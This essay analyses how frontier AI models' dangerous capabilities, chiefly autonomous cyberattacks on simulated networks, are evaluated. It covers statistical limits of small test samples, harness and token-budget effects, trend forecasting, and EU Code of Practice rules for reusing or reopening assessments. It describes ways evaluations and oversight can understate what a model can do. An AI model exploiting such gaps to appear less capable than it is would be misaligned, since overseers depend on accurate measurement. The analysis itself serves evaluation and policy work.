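The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

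It is tempting to conclude that a few more weeks of training doubled the success rate. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce a gap this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. Between them they had 9 successes in 20 runs, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 runs succeed. The numbers in brackets count the ways in which the April checkpoint gets 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the successes:

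p = 2 × (10 + 450 + 5,400 + 25,200) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

The factor of 2 adds the equally uneven splits in the April checkpoint's favour. Chance would therefore produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to meet that standard, since 8 gives a p-value of 0.07.

But these runs don't show that the checkpoints are equally good either. A 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate goes from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

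AISI describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger, and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, also supports this. The April checkpoint failed to complete it, while the May checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three completions are enough to show that the newer checkpoint can do this. It is less clear whether the extra training made the difference, because if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, comparing 0 with 3 completions gives a p of 0.21. Either way, anyone who took the April failure as a limit on "Mythos Preview" would have been wrong about the model of that name a month later.

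The successes are also limited to simulated networks that have no active defenders and don't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but says it cannot be sure whether the model can attack well-defended ones.

### The same weights in another harness

The clearest recent measurement of a harness's effect comes from a reasoning benchmark, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 on the day OpenAI began releasing the model, gave the model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the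 model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. With effort held constant, changing the harness still raised the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high one. The higher-scoring harness also cost less to run at every setting. Which setting did better also depended on the harness. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the Standard harness, but slightly higher with low reasoning in the Provider Adapter. Changing the harness could also reverse a comparison between two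 models.

Comparing models' scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, Astra led by 55 points, rather than the 92 points the reports implied.

Sol's score in the official harness understated its ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model got past the first level in that harness. Sol completed all six levels in OpenAI's harness, which retained reasoning and condensed the conversation. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's measurements of Astra support its explanation.

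ARC Prize reports scores from both harnesses, using the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to test a model with the tools its developer designed for it. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities mostly needs the second kind of result, since an attacker has no reason to use a harness that holds the model back. Astra's scores don't show how much a better harness would help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. For GPT-4 Turbo, at least, the effect on a cyber task was even larger.

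Results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. AISI limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, but says that this limit and its simple harness understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On the simulated networks, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and models were still improving when they reached that limit.

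### Behaviour without a known cause

Most capability evaluations record how often a system succeeds but not why. Even when the score is accurate, this makes it hard to give a causal reason why the result should hold elsewhere. In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so AISI noted that the failure didn't necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems.

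Suppose a model stops at step 11 of an attack. It may lack a technique for breaking into the next machine, or it may have lost track of its plan. A harness that keeps better notes could quickly fix the lost plan, but the missing technique might require new training or a manual that the model can consult. The evaluator could give the model either a summary of its progress or the missing technique, and see which one lets it continue. Both tests change only the model's inputs, so they don't require access to its weights. They identify what was limiting this system, and therefore which changes to the system should prompt a new test.

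Many developers test for simpler "precursor" capabilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and treat continued training as safe while the precursors are absent. This assumes that the dangerous capability causally depends on the precursors. Barnett and Thiergart object that a third factor might cause both to appear together. If a model can't carry out a long attack until it can exploit single flaws, then exploiting single flaws is a useful warning. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads in a similar way. But if a general improvement in planning produces both abilities, there may be no warning period, or one too short for the next scheduled evaluation to catch the precursor in time.

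Evaluators usually lack the access they need to find causes inside a model. Charnock and colleagues report that many outside evaluators have only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers but not examine activations or fine-tune the model. They often have only days to work. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to activations and gradients would make elicitation more effective and help evaluators miss fewer capabilities. It would also allow ablation and patching, although researchers have so far used these mainly to explain behaviours much simpler than a 32-step attack.

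### Forecasting from earlier models

When the cause of a capability is unknown, forecasts about untested models have to extend the trend from earlier ones. AISI tracks a model's time horizon, the length of cyber task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so the trend looked stable. However, the next two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both greatly exceeded the trend.

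A trend that does not depend on any single model in the sample can thus still predict the next model poorly. AISI does not present its curve as a prediction, and it cautions that estimates of the longest horizons rest on only six tasks, which the latest models almost always complete.

A second inductive forecast concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the simulated networks.

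DeepSeek V4-Pro fits the headline range only partly. It was 5 months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not among the best at cyber tasks even then, so its lag on long attacks is probably more than 7 months. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so both models may be somewhat closer to the frontier than its figures indicate.

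If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between August and November. AISI does not make this forecast, and says its result is "not predictive of whether future open weight models will replicate the more recent jumps". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. Kimi K3 came out in July, only three months after Mythos Preview, so this finding is consistent with either a lag of 4 to 7 months or a longer one.

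Knowing what causes the lag would improve the forecast. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, as a possible explanation for the gap. If open models get much of their cyber skill this way, the lag will depend on how freely their developers can collect outputs from closed models. A forecast based on past lags would then fail if a closed developer restricted access to its best model or filtered out its answers about cyberattacks.

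AISI also warns against inferring the lag on other capabilities from its cyber results. Different abilities may depend on different training data and may be easier or harder to distil, so an open model that was 4 months behind on cyberattacks could be 2 or 20 months behind on biology.

An open model's success rate matters less to defenders because attempts are cheap. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with the two Claude Opus models but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so fifty attempts with the DeepSeek model would cost about $60.

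### When an earlier assessment may stand

Testing every model from scratch is slow, so regulators and developers have rules for relying on an earlier assessment. The EU's AI Act requires developers to manage "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks, from their most capable general-purpose models. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, its safety and security part is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

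Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. There are three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On light-weight, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, all the new model's scores are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
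3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is greater.

Outside evaluators do not have to test a qualifying model for that risk, before or after its release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also does not have to update its report to the regulator every six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer need not publish a summary of that report. The developer still has to give the regulator a justification for the comparison.

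*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the same practice among developers. It calls the practice a relative capability assessment and says that it is usually enough for models behind the frontier. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains how it could work within a family of models. If Anthropic trained Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, showed that Opus was safe and gave the smaller two similar safeguards, it would have little further work on those two.

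The second condition assumes that a model with lower benchmark scores will also be less dangerous. This inductive inference is safer than most in this area because it goes from a stronger model to a weaker one. However, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that two models may do equally well on general tests while one is better in a narrow area that matters for the risk. The Code reduces this problem by also requiring benchmarks for the specific risk.

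Comparing a new model's score with a reference model's can't remove errors in the original assessment of the reference model. If evaluators failed to elicit a capability in the reference model, they may wrongly conclude that it is safe, then make the same mistake about every model that scores no higher. A harness can also reverse the order of two models' scores, so the choice of harness could determine whether the new model meets that condition.

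The third condition resembles Steel's simple induction and shares its weakness. A developer who knows less about the two models can name fewer differences between them. To guard against this, the Code requires the developer to know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which makes it hard to use a competitor's closed model as the reference. It also requires a wider safety margin when the developer lacks information.

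A more serious weakness is that the reference model may never have gone through the Code's assessment. Any model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The argument then rests largely on the absence of known harm. This exception should matter less over time, because few of today's most advanced models would score as low as one from before July 2025.

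Newer reference models must have completed the full assessment. This appears to prevent a chain in which each model is slightly more capable than the last and none is fully assessed, although the text doesn't address chains directly. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The dependent model could stay on the market during that time, unless other parts of the Code required the developer to withdraw it.

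### What reopens an assessment

An assessment of one version of a model can also go out of date. The European Commission's chapter requires a developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One such ground is a material change in what the model can do, for instance through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Others are a change in how products use the model, a serious incident, and new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

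These triggers are changes that alter what a system can do, and the results for Astra and GPT-5.5 show why harnesses and computation belong among them. The requirement to update reports on the most capable models every six months applies even if nobody has identified such a change, so it offers some protection against changes that nobody thought to list. Better evaluation methods also justify reassessing a model that hasn't changed. The new harness for GPT-4 Turbo would have been a good reason to recheck any conclusion based on its original 5% result.

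The Code also includes requirements meant to keep the first assessment valid for longer. Evaluators must elicit at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could, and must test the model with tools like those it will have in use. The developer must then leave a safety margin for capabilities the evaluators missed and for later improvements. The Code does not specify the size of this margin, which for GPT-4 Turbo would have had to cover an increase from 5% to 100%.

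Developers' own frameworks address similar questions. The Frontier Model Forum lists frameworks from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, and says that each uses assessments to find out whether a model has capabilities the developer specified beforehand. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on the timing and outside review of its Risk Reports.

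GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an earlier version of the policy from the same year, which requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report if a decision to go ahead with a model depends partly on its marginal risk. Marginal risk normally means the risk a model adds to what other models already pose. To estimate it, a developer needs to know what its competitors' models can do, but it can usually test them only from outside. If poor elicitation leads it to underestimate those models, it will overestimate the risk its own model adds. The estimate may also become too low if a competitor later withdraws a model or adds safeguards.

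A threshold can also change while the model stays the same. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its definition of the capability threshold for AI research and development, after readers found the wording unclear. It said the change didn't significantly affect the substance. A larger change would require the company to check whether models below the old threshold were also below the new one.

All these rules require someone to judge whether a change is material, often before running the tests that would show it, which is another form of the extrapolator's circle. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for outside evaluators when an update is minor, with deeper access for large jumps in capability, but a developer may not know at first which kind of update it has. The Code addresses this by requiring lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points in a model's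 development, and a fuller assessment if the results warrant it.

Light tests help only if they can detect a change that matters. With ten runs of each checkpoint, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% is not statistically significant. A developer who treated "no significant difference" as "no material change" could therefore keep an old assessment in place by running too few tests. A better rule would require evidence that any increase is smaller than a stated amount. If the true success rate had stayed at 30%, the developer would need about 260 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, a rise of more than 10 percentage points. At $85 a run, this would cost about $22,000 per checkpoint.
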